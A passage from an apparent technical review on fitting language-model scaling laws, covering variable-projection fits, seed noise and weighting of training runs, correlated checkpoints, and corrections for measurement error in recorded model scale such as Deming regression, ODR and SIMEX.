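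| Range of sizes | α = 0.34, β = 0.28, centred | Same exponents, drifting | α = 0.465, β = 0.155, centred | Same exponents, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | +11.6% | −1.7% | +34.6% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | +9.8% | −6.5% | +30.0% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | +6.9% | −13.9% | +23.0% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | +3.1% | −23.1% | +14.0% |

A wide range makes the curve less like a parabola, and a narrow one makes the fit more sensitive to where the range is centred. The two errors have opposite signs in these examples and partly cancel at ±16×, but a developer can't rely on them cancelling.

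Czech and colleagues also tried the method on real data, by digitising the Llama 3 runs and extrapolating to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the largest Llama 3 model. Their parabola fit gave a token exponent of 0.5368, matching the 0.537 in Meta's report. The recommended token count was about 60% higher than that from a direct fit to the same runs. They estimate that a developer could have reached the same loss with the best split and saved 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

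The benchmark is itself a fitted Chinchilla law, extended thousands of times beyond the runs, so the 6.5% measures a disagreement between two methods and is waste only if the direct fit is right. The shape of the curve is also not the main cause, because Llama 3's exponents are nearly equal, and a simulation with those exponents and the threefold drift gave a loss of only 0.2%. In simulations of two multimodal models with very unequal exponents, the loss was 8% and 10%. Most of the Llama 3 disagreement disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves had no clear minimum. The same cleaning cut the loss on the Chinchilla runs from 37.9% to a still substantial 12.5%.

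### Solving for three constants and searching for two

The replacement that Czech and colleagues propose is variable projection, a technique that splits the constants into those that need a search and those that don't. For fixed α and β, the quantities N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for every run. The Chinchilla law is then a linear regression with coefficients E, A and B, and least squares gives them exactly, without a starting point or a stopping rule. Only the two exponents are left to search for:

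1. Lay a 32 × 32 grid over plausible values of α and β.
2. At each of the 1,024 points, solve for the best E, A and B and record the sum of squared errors.
3. Start a local search in α and β from the best point, solving for E, A and B again at every step.

Spreading the same 1,024 starting points over five constants would allow only four values of each. Removing A and B from the search also removes its flattest directions. In the synthetic example, this reduces the factor by which the curvatures differ from 350 billion to 11.

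On noise-free data, variable projection recovered all five constants almost exactly. A careful direct fit did nearly as well, with errors of around 10^−5 percent, but its accuracy depends heavily on its set-up. In the earlier web version, Open Athena reported a direct fit that missed A by up to 30% on perfect data. Czech and colleagues then added noise to a difficult case, with very unequal exponents and drifting sizes, and ran 9,216 fits by each method. The worst error in a was 716% for the parabola method, 296% for a direct fit from a single random start, 44% for a direct fit by the Chinchilla recipe and 34% for variable projection. They chose conditions that hurt the parabola method, but it also did worse in conditions that favoured it. With equal exponents and well-centred sizes, its estimates of the token exponent had about eight times the variance of the other two methods' estimates.

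Variable projection works only for squared errors in the loss itself. Taking the logarithm of the predicted loss, as the Chinchilla recipe does, removes the linearity in E, A and B, and so does using the Huber loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei point this out and add that, in their experience, the logarithmic criterion extrapolates better, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

Czech and colleagues fitted the 217 reconstructed Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOP under several criteria. Squared error in the loss gave E = 1.91 and β = 0.46, squared error in the logarithm of the loss gave 1.89 and 0.44, and a Huber loss gave 1.83 and 0.41. At Chinchilla's compute, all three fits put the best ratio at between six and eight tokens per parameter, well below the 18 of the Epoch AI refit. Changing the criterion moved the ratio by only one or two tokens per parameter, so the gap from the Epoch AI refit probably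 comes from the choice of runs. Epoch AI's 240 runs include some above 10^21 FLOP.

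## How noisy are training runs, and how should they be weighted?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed finish at slightly different losses. The seed is a number that determines the parameters' random starting values and the random order of the training text, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the loss varies by chance. The size of this noise limits how precise a fit can be, and how it differs between runs determines how much weight each run should get.

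### How much repeated runs differ

Choshen and colleagues give the largest figure, an unpredictable change of up to 4% in loss between initialisations. At a loss of 2.3 nats, that is 0.09 nats, which is equivalent to almost a fourfold change in compute if the floor is 1.8 nats and the compute exponent is 0.15. The 4% figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical error. It is based partly on a 3.5% spread across retrainings of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, and partly on a literature survey in which the researchers found no widely adopted modelling change with an effect below 4%.

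Recent seed studies of GPT-style models mostly find standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.01 nats, or roughly 0.1% to 0.4% of the loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats over five seeds of a model with about 50 million parameters. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), two seeds of a standard transformer differed by 0.009 nats at 191 million parameters and by 0.006 at 374 million. *SPICE* (2026) cites a study of 134-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation over four seeds was at most 0.011. *SPICE* itself uses one run per configuration to leave more compute for tuning, and notes that other recent pretraining studies do the same. Most scaling ladders therefore don't include a direct measurement of noise.

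A model's starting values and the order of its training text seem to contribute about equally to the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added up independently, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Almost any small disturbance early in training seems to produce most of the final spread, although a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third.

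Some runs deviate much more than others. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model agreed closely except when the learning rate was constant and at its highest setting. At that setting, the loss sometimes spiked, and models that did not recover finished with a much higher loss. A single standard deviation is a poor summary of such a mixture of ordinary and failed runs.

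Part of the noise comes from measurement. A validation set is a finite sample of text, so the measured loss has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss across the n test sequences. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 sequences and estimated this error at 0.0006 nats, under a quarter of the total noise. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.001 to 0.002 nats on its held-out text. When all runs use the same validation text, they share much of this error, which moves every loss in the same direction and affects the fitted floor more than the exponent.

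The error from imperfect tuning does not average out, but a larger search reduces it. Lourie and colleagues derive that with M randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, the expected excess over the best attainable loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Doubling the search therefore cuts the excess by 75% when γ = 1, but by only 29% when γ = 4. They find that γ falls to about one in larger models.

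Choosing the best run from a search creates a smaller error in the opposite direction. If four settings are equally good and the seed noise is 0.003 nats, the lowest of the four losses is about 0.003 nats too low on average. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to such minima, but they smoothed the measured losses with a quadratic curve before choosing hyperparameters. Across four seeds, smoothing reduced the standard deviation of the batch size with the lowest loss from 18 sequences to 7.

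### Does noise shrink with scale?

Porian and colleagues give the most useful measurements for fitting. They trained several of their smaller models with seven seeds each and compared the spread in training loss with its average. For RefinedWeb, they set the standard deviation at 0.05 nats for losses above 7 and 0.002 for losses below 3, with a smooth transition in between. For OpenWebText2, where training was less stable, the standard deviation fell from 0.1 at a loss of 6 to 0.01 at a loss of 3. The noise therefore fell faster than the loss, but losses of 6 or 7 occur only very early in training. Over the five-run ladder's range of 3.8 to 2.3 nats, the noise under both rules is about twice as high for the smallest run as for the largest.

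In two other studies, noise stayed roughly proportional to the loss as model size changed. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) covers BERT models trained on chemical structures, with five seeds per size. The validation loss, with 95% confidence intervals, was 0.4696 ± 0.0053 for the smallest model and 0.1359 ± 0.0011 for the largest, so the absolute noise shrank almost fivefold but stayed near 1% of the loss. For recommendation models, *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports roughly constant noise in the logarithm of the loss, which also means the noise is a roughly constant percentage of the loss.

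Training settings can affect noise as much as size does. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times more seed noise at high learning rates or small batch sizes. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), however, the noise rose with batch size. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on three different samples of a billion tokens, its loss had a standard deviation of 0.0002 nats at a batch size of 32 and 0.003 at 256. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data changed too, so batch size may not be the cause. Well-tuned ladders change the learning rate and batch size with scale, so their noise could easily follow no simple rule.

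### The noise model inside a fitting criterion

Anyone who chooses a fitting criterion also chooses a noise model, often without stating it. Suppose that run j has a normally distributed error e_j with standard deviation σ_j. The probability of the observed losses is then a product of terms proportional to exp(−e_j²/2σ_j²)/σ_j. Taking the negative logarithm gives

Σ e_j²/(2σ_j²) + Σ ln σ_j

If all the σ_j are equal, the curve that makes the data most probable has the smallest sum of squared errors. Choshen and colleagues minimised squared errors in the loss itself, which is the right choice if every run has the same noise in nats. Minimising squared errors in ln L is right if every run has the same percentage noise, because a small error ΔL changes ln L by about ΔL/L.

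The recommendation study is unusual in stating its noise model, which is independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance in ln L. Li and colleagues list absolute error, squared error and the Huber loss as the usual criteria. Absolute error corresponds to noise in which large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The Huber loss on errors in ln L, which Mlodozeniec and Frei call the most common choice, corresponds to equal percentage noise with some allowance for large errors.

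Fitting a straight line to ln(L − E) gives an error of fixed size more weight as the loss approaches the floor E, because a small error ΔL changes ln(L − E) by about ΔL/(L − E). For each run in the five-run ladder, the table shows the weight each criterion gives to a squared error in the loss, relative to the smallest run.

| x | Loss | Squared error in L | Squared error in ln L | Squared error in ln(L − E) |
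|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 1 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 1 | 2.7 | 15.8 |

Switching between raw and log loss changes the runs' relative weights by less than a factor of three, but switching from raw loss to ln(L − E) changes them by a factor of about 16. If the noise in the loss is the same in every run, the variance of ln(L − E) is about 16 times as large for the largest run as for the smallest, yet ordinary least squares weights the two equally. The factor also depends on the assumed floor E, and rises from 16 to 22 if E is raised from 1.8 to 1.9.

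Under Porian and colleagues' rules, the log loss is the best choice here. A twofold difference in standard deviation is a fourfold difference in variance, which is closer to the criterion for the log loss (2.7) than to those for the raw loss (1) or ln(L − E) (16). But the choice between raw and log loss has little effect on precision. If the noise in nats is equal across the ladder and all three constants are free, fitting the log loss gives the exponent a standard error only 3% larger than fitting the raw loss does.

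### Weighted least squares

Weighted least squares corrects for uneven noise by multiplying each squared error by a weight w_j = 1/σ_j². For a straight line, with u = ln x and y = ln(L − E), the slope is

b = Σ w_j(u_j − ū)(y_j − ȳ) / Σ w_j(u_j − ū)²

where ū and ȳ are now weighted averages, such as ū = Σ w_j u_j / Σ w_j. If the weights are correct, the variance of the slope is 1 / Σ w_j(u_j − ū)². Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the fitted line, but it does change this variance. A fit therefore needs only the relative noise of the runs, while its error bars need the actual size.

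To fit a curve with an unknown floor E, a computer searches for the constants that minimize the squared errors in the loss, with the same weights as before. If the loss has noise σ, ln(L − E) has noise of about σ/(L − E), so a line fitted to ln(L − E) needs weights of (L − E)²/σ². On the ladder, these weights exactly cancel the 16-fold distortion.

With a known floor of 1.8 and equal noise in the loss of every run, the variance of the fitted exponent is 1.76 times as large without weights as with them, so ignoring the weights loses as much information as discarding 43% of the runs. Both estimates are still very precise. With noise of 0.005 nats, an exponent of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.0010 without weights and 0.0007 with them. The usual formula for the unweighted standard error assumes equal noise in ln(L − E), so it gives a value about 15% too low.

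Estimating the floor reduces precision much more than poor weighting does. With the same noise and the floor fitted as a free parameter, the standard error of the exponent rises to 0.0033, and the floor's is 0.024 nats. A forecast at x = 10^7, 1,000 times the largest run, has a standard error of 0.013 nats, equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about 1.6. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 real runs, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

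Weights can come from repeated seeds at every scale, but this requires many extra training runs and can make the fit worse. With five seeds, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 35%, and because the weight depends on its square, a weight can easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is usually better to measure the noise at a few small scales and fit a smooth curve to those measurements. Estimating the weights from the residuals needs no extra runs, but the residuals also include any error in the scaling-law formula.

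Porian and colleagues used smooth interpolation to find the best model size for each compute budget. To estimate the uncertainty of each best size, they repeatedly added random noise of the estimated size to the measured losses, found the minimum again, and measured the spread of the minima. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the best size, weighting each budget by the inverse square of its uncertainty. To avoid giving any budget too much weight, they kept each uncertainty at or above a third of the spacing between model sizes on the logarithmic scale.

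A researcher who wants only better error bars can keep the unweighted fit and use heteroscedasticity-consistent standard errors, which estimate each run's noise from its own residual but work poorly with only a few runs. Weights change the estimate substantially when the formula is wrong, because they determine which part of the data the curve fits most closely. Ajroldi and colleagues found that a Chinchilla law predicted the losses of held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models with a root-mean-square error of 0.0174 nats, compared with 0.0056 for the Skaling law, which has an extra constant. Their seed noise was 0.0027 nats at 50 million parameters, so most of the Chinchilla law's error probably came from its shape.

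### Checkpoints of one run are not independent

Each fit in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses 200 to 800 checkpoints from different stages of training, model sizes and seeds. The fits are made with a standard curve-fitting program that by default treats every point as independent, but a run whose loss is 0.01 nats too high at 80% of training is probably still too high at 90%.

Suppose that a fraction ρ of the noise variance is common to all m checkpoints of a run. The variance of their average error is then

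(v/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where v is the variance of a single checkpoint. With independent errors, the bracket would be 1. For ten runs of 50 checkpoints each and ρ = 0.9, it is 45, so the 500 points contain as much information about the effect of model size as 11 independent ones. Error bars for that effect that assume independence are too narrow by a factor of 6.7. The effect of training tokens is different, because comparing two checkpoints of the same run cancels the error that they share. An ordinary fit can therefore overstate the uncertainty of the token exponent and understate that of the size exponent.

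Checkpoints improve predictions even though they are not independent. They require no extra training and show how loss falls with tokens. Choshen and colleagues fitted over 1,000 laws to published model families and tested each on the family's largest model. Laws fitted only to the end of training did significantly worse than laws fitted to whole training curves. But for families such as OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. The test somewhat favoured laws fitted to checkpoints, because it scored them on later checkpoints of the largest model as well as on its final loss.

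Fitting more checkpoints does not correct for a bad training run. Choshen and colleagues found that a single badly behaved model could cause large errors, and that adding a larger model sometimes made predictions worse. They tried to identify such models by leaving out one at a time and predicting it from the rest, but this failed. In 58% of cases, removing the model that was hardest to predict gave the worst forecast of the target. They recommend using at least five models and prefer training more sizes to repeating a size with new seeds, because each new size also provides information about scale.

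Losses from the middle of a run also have an error that depends on model size. Ajroldi and colleagues found that larger models gain more than smaller ones from the lower learning rate at the end of training, so losses measured before the learning rate falls understate the advantage of size. Adjusting for correlation does not correct this error.

Researchers can get realistic error bars by resampling whole runs with replacement, keeping each run's checkpoints together, and refitting the law to each sample. Ajroldi and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples and obtained a floor of 1.42 ± 0.25 for the Chinchilla law and 1.03 ± 0.09 for Skaling. Their runs with different token budgets branch off longer runs, so a stricter version would also keep the branches of each long run together. In their tuned experiments, Porian and colleagues read losses for several compute budgets from the same run, which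 roughly halved the compute needed, but they added independent noise to each loss. Treating the noise as independent may partly explain why their 95% interval for the exponent of the best model size on RefinedWeb is narrow, at 0.49 to 0.50.

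## What does error in the recorded scale do to the exponent, and how do corrections work?

Noise in the loss makes a fitted exponent less precise but leaves it right on average. Random error in the recorded scale (the parameter count, token count or compute) also flattens the fitted line, and adding more runs does not remove that bias. Statisticians call the flattening attenuation and the general problem errors in variables. *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression* (Gillard, 2010) dates the earliest solutions to the 1870s. *Orthogonal Distance Regression* (Boggs and Rogers, 1989) calls Wayne Fuller's *Measurement Error Models* (1987) the definitive modern treatment. Nearly all the corrections need information about the errors from outside the runs.

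### Why the slope shrinks

Suppose the loss floor is known. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of a run's true scale and y the base-10 logarithm of its reducible loss, so both are measured in decades (factors of ten). The scaling law is then a line, y = c − αu + v, where v is noise in the loss. The recorded log scale is w = u + e, where the error e averages zero and is unrelated to u and v.

The OLS slope of y on w is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The covariance is −α·var(u), because e is unrelated to everything in y. The variance is var(u) + var(e). With many runs, the fitted slope is therefore −αλ, where

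λ = var(u) / (var(u) + var(e))

The error cancels out of the top of the fraction and stays in the bottom, so λ is always below 1.

Error in the recorded scale flattens the fitted line. The runs with the largest recorded scales are, on average, smaller than recorded, because some are in that group only because their records are too high. Their losses are therefore higher on average than those of runs that truly have the recorded scale. Similarly, the runs with the smallest recorded scales are larger than recorded on average, so their losses are too low.

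With many runs at each of five scales one decade apart, the variance of u is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. If the recorded scales have a standard error of 0.5 decades, about a factor of three, then λ = 2/2.25 = 0.89, and a true exponent of 0.15 is estimated as 0.133. The table shows the effect of other errors, including on a forecast five decades from the centre of the data.

| Error in recorded scale | λ | Fitted exponent | Forecast of reducible loss | Compute equivalent |
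|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 decades (factor of 1.26) | 0.995 | 0.149 | 0.9% high | 1.06× |
| 0.25 decades (factor of 1.8) | 0.970 | 0.145 | 5% high | 1.4× |
| 0.5 decades (factor of 3.2) | 0.889 | 0.133 | 21% high | 3.6× |
| 1 decade (factor of 10) | 0.667 | 0.100 | 78% high | 46× |

λ depends on the square of the error, so attenuation is tiny for errors of 20% or 30% and severe for errors of a factor of ten.

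With a ladder of only five runs, the same error of 0.5 decades makes the average fitted exponent 5% too low instead of 11%, but individual fits vary around that average by about 14%. A recorded scale that is too high by e puts its run above the true line by αe, which has nearly the same effect on the fit as an error of αe in the loss. So with five runs, one bad record at the end of the ladder, where leverage is highest, is a bigger danger than attenuation. With hundreds of models, the individual errors average out but the attenuation remains.

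If every run's parameter count is too high by the same factor, the points all shift sideways together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* derives that this changes the fitted A but not the exponent.

### When the truth scatters around the record

The derivation assumed classical error, in which the recorded value scatters around the true value. An outsider who estimates a finished model's compute from limited evidence makes this kind of error. In Berkson error, the true value u scatters around the recorded value w, so u = w + e, with e unrelated to w. This happens when someone assigns a nominal value. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes on measurement error, give the example of workers who all receive the same estimated exposure because they share a job title. A training team would make the same kind of error if it planned runs of 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP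 and recorded those figures instead of the compute they used.

Substituting u = w + e into the law gives y = c − αw − αe + v. The term −αe is unrelated to w, so it adds noise to the loss. The fitted slope and intercept are still right on average, but the points scatter more widely.

This holds for the exponent even if the law has a floor. If e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in natural-log units, averaging A·x^−α over the error multiplies it by exp(α²σ²/2) at every recorded scale. A fit to the loss therefore recovers the right floor and exponent, with a slightly larger A. For an exponent of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.5 decades, A rises by 1.5%.

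Correcting Berkson error as if it were classical would therefore make an accurate exponent too steep. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart, and Carroll and Ruppert warn that some records contain both. They suggest asking whether someone could measure the individual case directly and more than once. If so, the error is probably classical.

### Correcting a straight line

The simplest correction divides the fitted slope by λ:

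1. Estimate var(e). The best evidence is a subset of runs whose true scale is known. Failing that, two independent estimates of each run's scale will do, since the variance of their difference is 2·var(e).
2. Subtract var(e) from the variance of the recorded scales to get var(u), and calculate λ.
3. Divide the OLS slope by λ.

The error must also carry no extra information about the loss. If someone had guessed a model's compute partly from its performance, e and v would be correlated, and dividing by λ would give the wrong exponent.

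Carroll and Ruppert call it a bad idea to borrow λ from another dataset. Their example is a diet questionnaire given to Boston nurses and to a national sample. The variance of the differences between repeat answers was almost the same in both groups, at 47 and 45, but the variance of the sums was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample, because the national sample had more varied diets. These figures imply a λ of about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample. In a scaling ladder, λ likewise depends on the range of sizes. With five sizes, an error of 0.5 decades gives λ = 0.89 if they span four decades, but 0.67 if they span only two.

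Dividing by λ also magnifies uncertainty. In a study of saturated fat and breast cancer that Carroll and Ruppert describe, over 75% of the variation in recorded fat intake was error. The correction changed the coefficient from −0.97 to −4.67, with a 95% interval from −10.37 to −1.38. On a five-run ladder with errors of 0.5 decades, the corrected exponent is about 6% too high on average, so the correction replaces one bias with another of about the same size. Corrections for measurement error generally need large samples. In simulations in *Robust Line Estimation With Errors in Both Variables*, the standard errors-in-variables estimator was suitable only for large samples with no outliers.

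**Deming regression** starts from a different known quantity. Write s_ww and s_yy for the variances of the recorded scales and losses, s_wy for their covariance, and b for the true slope. Gillard sets out three equations:

s_ww = var(u) + var(e)
s_yy = b²·var(u) + var(v)
s_wy = b·var(u)

There are four unknowns, so no amount of data can determine the slope without one more fact. Deming regression assumes that the ratio q = var(v)/var(e) is known. Eliminating the variances leaves a quadratic equation in b, with the solution

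b = [s_yy − q·s_ww + √((s_yy − q·s_ww)² + 4q·s_wy²)] / (2s_wy)

When q is very large, all the error is in the loss and b is the OLS slope, s_wy/s_ww. When q is zero, all the error is in the scale and b = s_yy/s_wy, which is the OLS slope divided by R². Every other value of q gives a slope between these two.

This gives a check that needs no outside information. If a line through the logarithm of the reducible loss has an R² of 0.99, no assumption about q can raise the exponent by more than about 1%. Large random errors in scale would lower R² noticeably, since an error of 0.5 decades scatters the runs around the line by about 17% of their reducible loss, far more than the usual seed noise. The check works only if the law really is a line, there are enough runs for R² to be reliable, and the errors are independent from run to run.

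### The trap in orthogonal regression

With q = 1, Deming regression becomes orthogonal regression, which minimises the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. For scaling laws, this gives almost the same exponent as ordinary least squares, even though it treats the two axes equally.

In the many-run example with errors of 0.5 decades, s_ww = 2.25, s_wy = −0.3 and s_yy = 0.045, ignoring the tiny noise in the loss. The true exponent is 0.15, but the formula with q = 1 gives 0.1336 and OLS gives 0.1333. The two estimates are close because, on a line this shallow, the perpendicular distance to a point is almost the same as the vertical distance. Setting q = 1 assumes that a recorded loss is as uncertain, in decades, as a recorded scale. If the noise in the loss is 0.7% of the reducible loss, or 0.003 decades, the right value of q is (0.003/0.5)² = 0.000036, and the formula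 gives 0.15.

Gillard notes a related complaint that orthogonal regression gives a different line when the units of one axis change. This doesn't happen if the analyst rescales q along with the units.

A correction can also make the exponent too large. *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* argues that people often overestimate the slope because they ignore equation error, which is real scatter of the true values around the line. For training runs, equation error includes seed noise and uneven tuning. If an analyst calculates q only from the sampling error of the validation set, the formula treats the scatter from these sources as error in the recorded scales. For example, if the scales are exact and imperfect tuning scatters the reducible losses by 10%, OLS gives an exponent of 0.15, and Deming regression with q near zero gives 0.156.

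### Different errors for different runs

Deming regression treats every run as equally uncertain. The geophysicist Derek York solved the problem for points that each have their own errors on both axes, which may be correlated. Wehr and Saleska (2017), in *The long-solved problem of the best-fit straight line*, describe the solution as exact and general for independent points with normal errors, and almost unknown outside geophysics. It minimises Σ W_j(y_j − a − bw_j)², with weights

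W_j = 1 / (var(v_j) + b²·var(e_j) − 2b·cov(e_j, v_j))

Multiplying an error in a run's log scale by the size of the slope gives the equivalent error in its log reducible loss. With a slope of −0.15, an error of 0.1 decades in scale is equivalent to an error of 0.015 decades, or 3.5%, in reducible loss. The weights depend on the slope b, so the calculation starts from a trial value of b and updates it until it stops changing.

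The update has to account for the weights changing with b. Calculating the weights, running ordinary weighted least squares and repeating is a mistake, because if every run has the same errors, all the weights are equal and the procedure just returns the OLS slope.

York's method needs a standard error on both axes for every run, and it ignores equation error unless the analyst adds it to var(v_j). Akritas and Bershady's *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* extends OLS to allow for both measurement errors that vary between points and real scatter around the line.

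Another approach does not require knowing the error variances. It uses an instrument, a second variable that is related to the true scale but not to the recording error or the noise in the loss. The analyst regresses the loss on the instrument, regresses the recorded scale on the instrument, and divides the first slope by the second. In a diet study from Carroll and Ruppert, this raised a slope from 0.48 to 0.86 but doubled its standard error, from 0.10 to 0.20. In a planned ladder of runs, each run's planned scale could serve as the instrument, provided that the recording errors do not depend on it. Grouping runs by their recorded scale is weaker, because the recording error affects the grouping.

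Gillard also reviews estimators that use the skewness of the data in place of a known variance. They don't work for an evenly spaced ladder, which has no skewness. In one simulation study he describes, they performed well with 50 observations and badly with 25.

### Why a law with a floor has no single λ

If the fit has to estimate the floor, λ no longer describes the bias in the exponent, because random error in scale flattens the curve's bend more than its slope, and the fit relies on the bend to locate the floor.

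Suppose many runs at each of the five sizes follow the five-run ladder's law, L = 1.8 + 2x^−0.15, with exact losses but errors of 0.5 decades in the recorded scales. A quadratic fitted to these points has 89% of the correct slope but only 57% of the correct bend. The least-squares fit of E + A/x^a to the losses gives an exponent of 0.079 instead of 0.15 and a floor of 1.09 instead of 1.8. It forecasts a loss of 1.80 at x = 10^7, where the true loss is 1.98. With a known floor, the same errors give a forecast of 2.02, so estimating the floor changes the forecast from 0.04 too high to 0.18 too low.

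Even an error of 0.1 decades in the recorded scale lowers the exponent, by 0.5% if the floor is known and by about 4% if the fit also estimates the floor.

The result also depends on how the true scales are distributed. If their logarithms followed a normal distribution, a fit to the loss would recover the right floor, and the exponent would be multiplied by exactly λ. An evenly spaced set of sizes, however, stops abruptly at both ends. Because no run is truly smaller than the smallest size, a very small recorded scale is almost certainly too low. The average loss therefore stops rising towards the left-hand edge of the plot, where the true curve bends most.

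When a law has two correlated inputs, error in one also biases the coefficient of the other, as Carroll and Ruppert show for linear regression. The attenuation depends only on the variation that the inputs do not share. If token counts span four decades but have a standard deviation of only 0.3 decades among models of similar size, an error of 0.1 decades gives λ = 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, compared with 0.995 in the table. Some of the effect of tokens then appears as an effect of model size. The Chinchilla law is not linear in the logarithms of its inputs, but its size and token terms can trade off in a similar way.

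### Corrections that work on curves

**Orthogonal distance regression** (ODR) extends Deming regression to any smooth curve f. It gives each run an adjustable shift h_j in its scale and minimises

Σ [ (L_j − f(w_j + h_j))² / var(v_j) + h_j² / var(e_j) ]

where v_j is now the noise in the loss itself. Moving a run sideways to meet the curve adds to the second term, and leaving it above or below the curve adds to the first. The search has one extra unknown per run, but Boggs and Rogers describe an algorithm that takes about as much work per step as OLS.

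They and their colleagues tested ODR on simulated data with 51 evenly spaced points and four kinds of curve, including an exponential. When the ratio d of the two standard errors was known exactly, the bias of ODR was no worse than that of OLS in 98% of cases and clearly smaller in half. When d was wrong by up to a factor of ten, ODR was still no worse in 88%. Its joint confidence regions were more sensitive to errors in d and deteriorated when d was wrong by a factor of two.

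A default value of d can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the noise in the loss is 0.005 nats and the error in scale is 0.1 decades, or 0.23 in natural-log units, then d is about 0.02. A program that sets d to 1 is wrong by a factor of nearly 50, and its curve will be close to the OLS curve.

ODR estimates every true scale along with the curve, and Carroll and Ruppert call such an estimator "lousy" in nonlinear problems because it need not approach the truth as data accumulate. This is compatible with Boggs and Rogers's more favourable view, because they compared ODR only with OLS, and the theory behind ODR's error bars requires the errors to be small. ODR suits scaling ladders if the loss is measured almost exactly and runs stay close to the law. It is then nearly the same as swapping the axes and predicting the logarithm of scale from the loss, which puts the error in the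 predicted variable, as OLS assumes.

**Simulation-extrapolation** (SIMEX) makes the problem worse on purpose to learn how to undo it:

1. Add random noise to the recorded scales, with variance θ·var(e), so that the total error variance becomes (1 + θ)·var(e).
2. Refit the law. Repeat this many times and average the exponents.
3. Do the same for several values of θ, such as 1 and 2.
4. Draw a smooth curve through the averages, including the original fit at θ = 0, and extend it to θ = −1, where the error variance would be zero.

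In the many-run example with a known floor, the exponents at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.133, 0.120 and 0.109. Extrapolating to θ = −1 gives 0.149 with a quadratic and exactly 0.15 with a ratio of two straight lines, which is the correct form here. With an unknown floor, the exponents are 0.079, 0.056 and 0.045, and the extrapolation gives 0.113 with the quadratic and 0.143 with the ratio. The corrected exponent therefore depends on the choice of curve, and the data don't determine which curve to use. SIMEX works with any fitting procedure, but it needs var(e) and assumes classical error.

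**Latent-variable Bayesian fits** treat each run's true scale as unknown. The analyst specifies the probability of the recorded scale and the loss given the true scale, chooses a prior distribution for the true scales, and averages over them. Bartlett and Desmond (2023) show in *Marginalised Normal Regression* that the fitted slope depends strongly on the prior. For a straight line with equal errors and unknown scatter, a flat prior, under which a true scale could lie anywhere, gives s_wy/s_ww, the same attenuated slope as OLS. A normal prior whose mean and width are estimated from the data gives s_wy/(s_ww − var(e)), which is the OLS slope divided by λ.

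They applied three versions to the masses of more than 250 galaxy clusters, where the errors in the horizontal variable were large. The slope was 0.39 with the flat prior, 0.70 with the normal prior and 1.16 when they set each true value to its most likely position. In simulations with 10 to 4,000 points, the average bias with the normal prior never exceeded about one standard error, even when the true values were far from normally distributed.

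Their method handles curves by treating the function as a straight line across the width of each point's error. This approximation fails where the second derivative times the error exceeds the first derivative. For a power law with an exponent of 0.15, the error would have to be nearly three decades, so a scaling law curves gently enough for the approximation to hold. However, they tested for bias only on straight lines. Five runs also give little information about the mean and width of a prior.

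| Method | What the analyst must know in advance | Can it fit a floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by λ | Variance of the error in scale | No |
| Deming regression | Ratio of loss variance to scale variance, including equation error | No |
| York's method | Both errors for each run, and their correlation | No |
| Instrument | A second variable unrelated to either error | Only approximately |
| ODR | Ratio of the two errors for each run | Yes, if errors are small |
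| SIMEX | Variance of the error in scale, and a shape for the extrapolation | Yes |
| Latent-variable fit | Both errors for each run, and a form for the distribution of true scales | Yes, approximately |

### When the uncorrected slope is the right one

The corrected slope estimates how loss depends on true scale. For predicting a model's loss from its recorded scale, the OLS line is better, provided the model comes from the same population as the fitted ones and its record has the same kind of error. A model with an unusually large recorded scale probably has a somewhat smaller true scale, and the flatter OLS line already allows for this. Carroll and Ruppert write the prediction as the law applied to the expected true scale given the recorded scale, and λ enters through that expectation.

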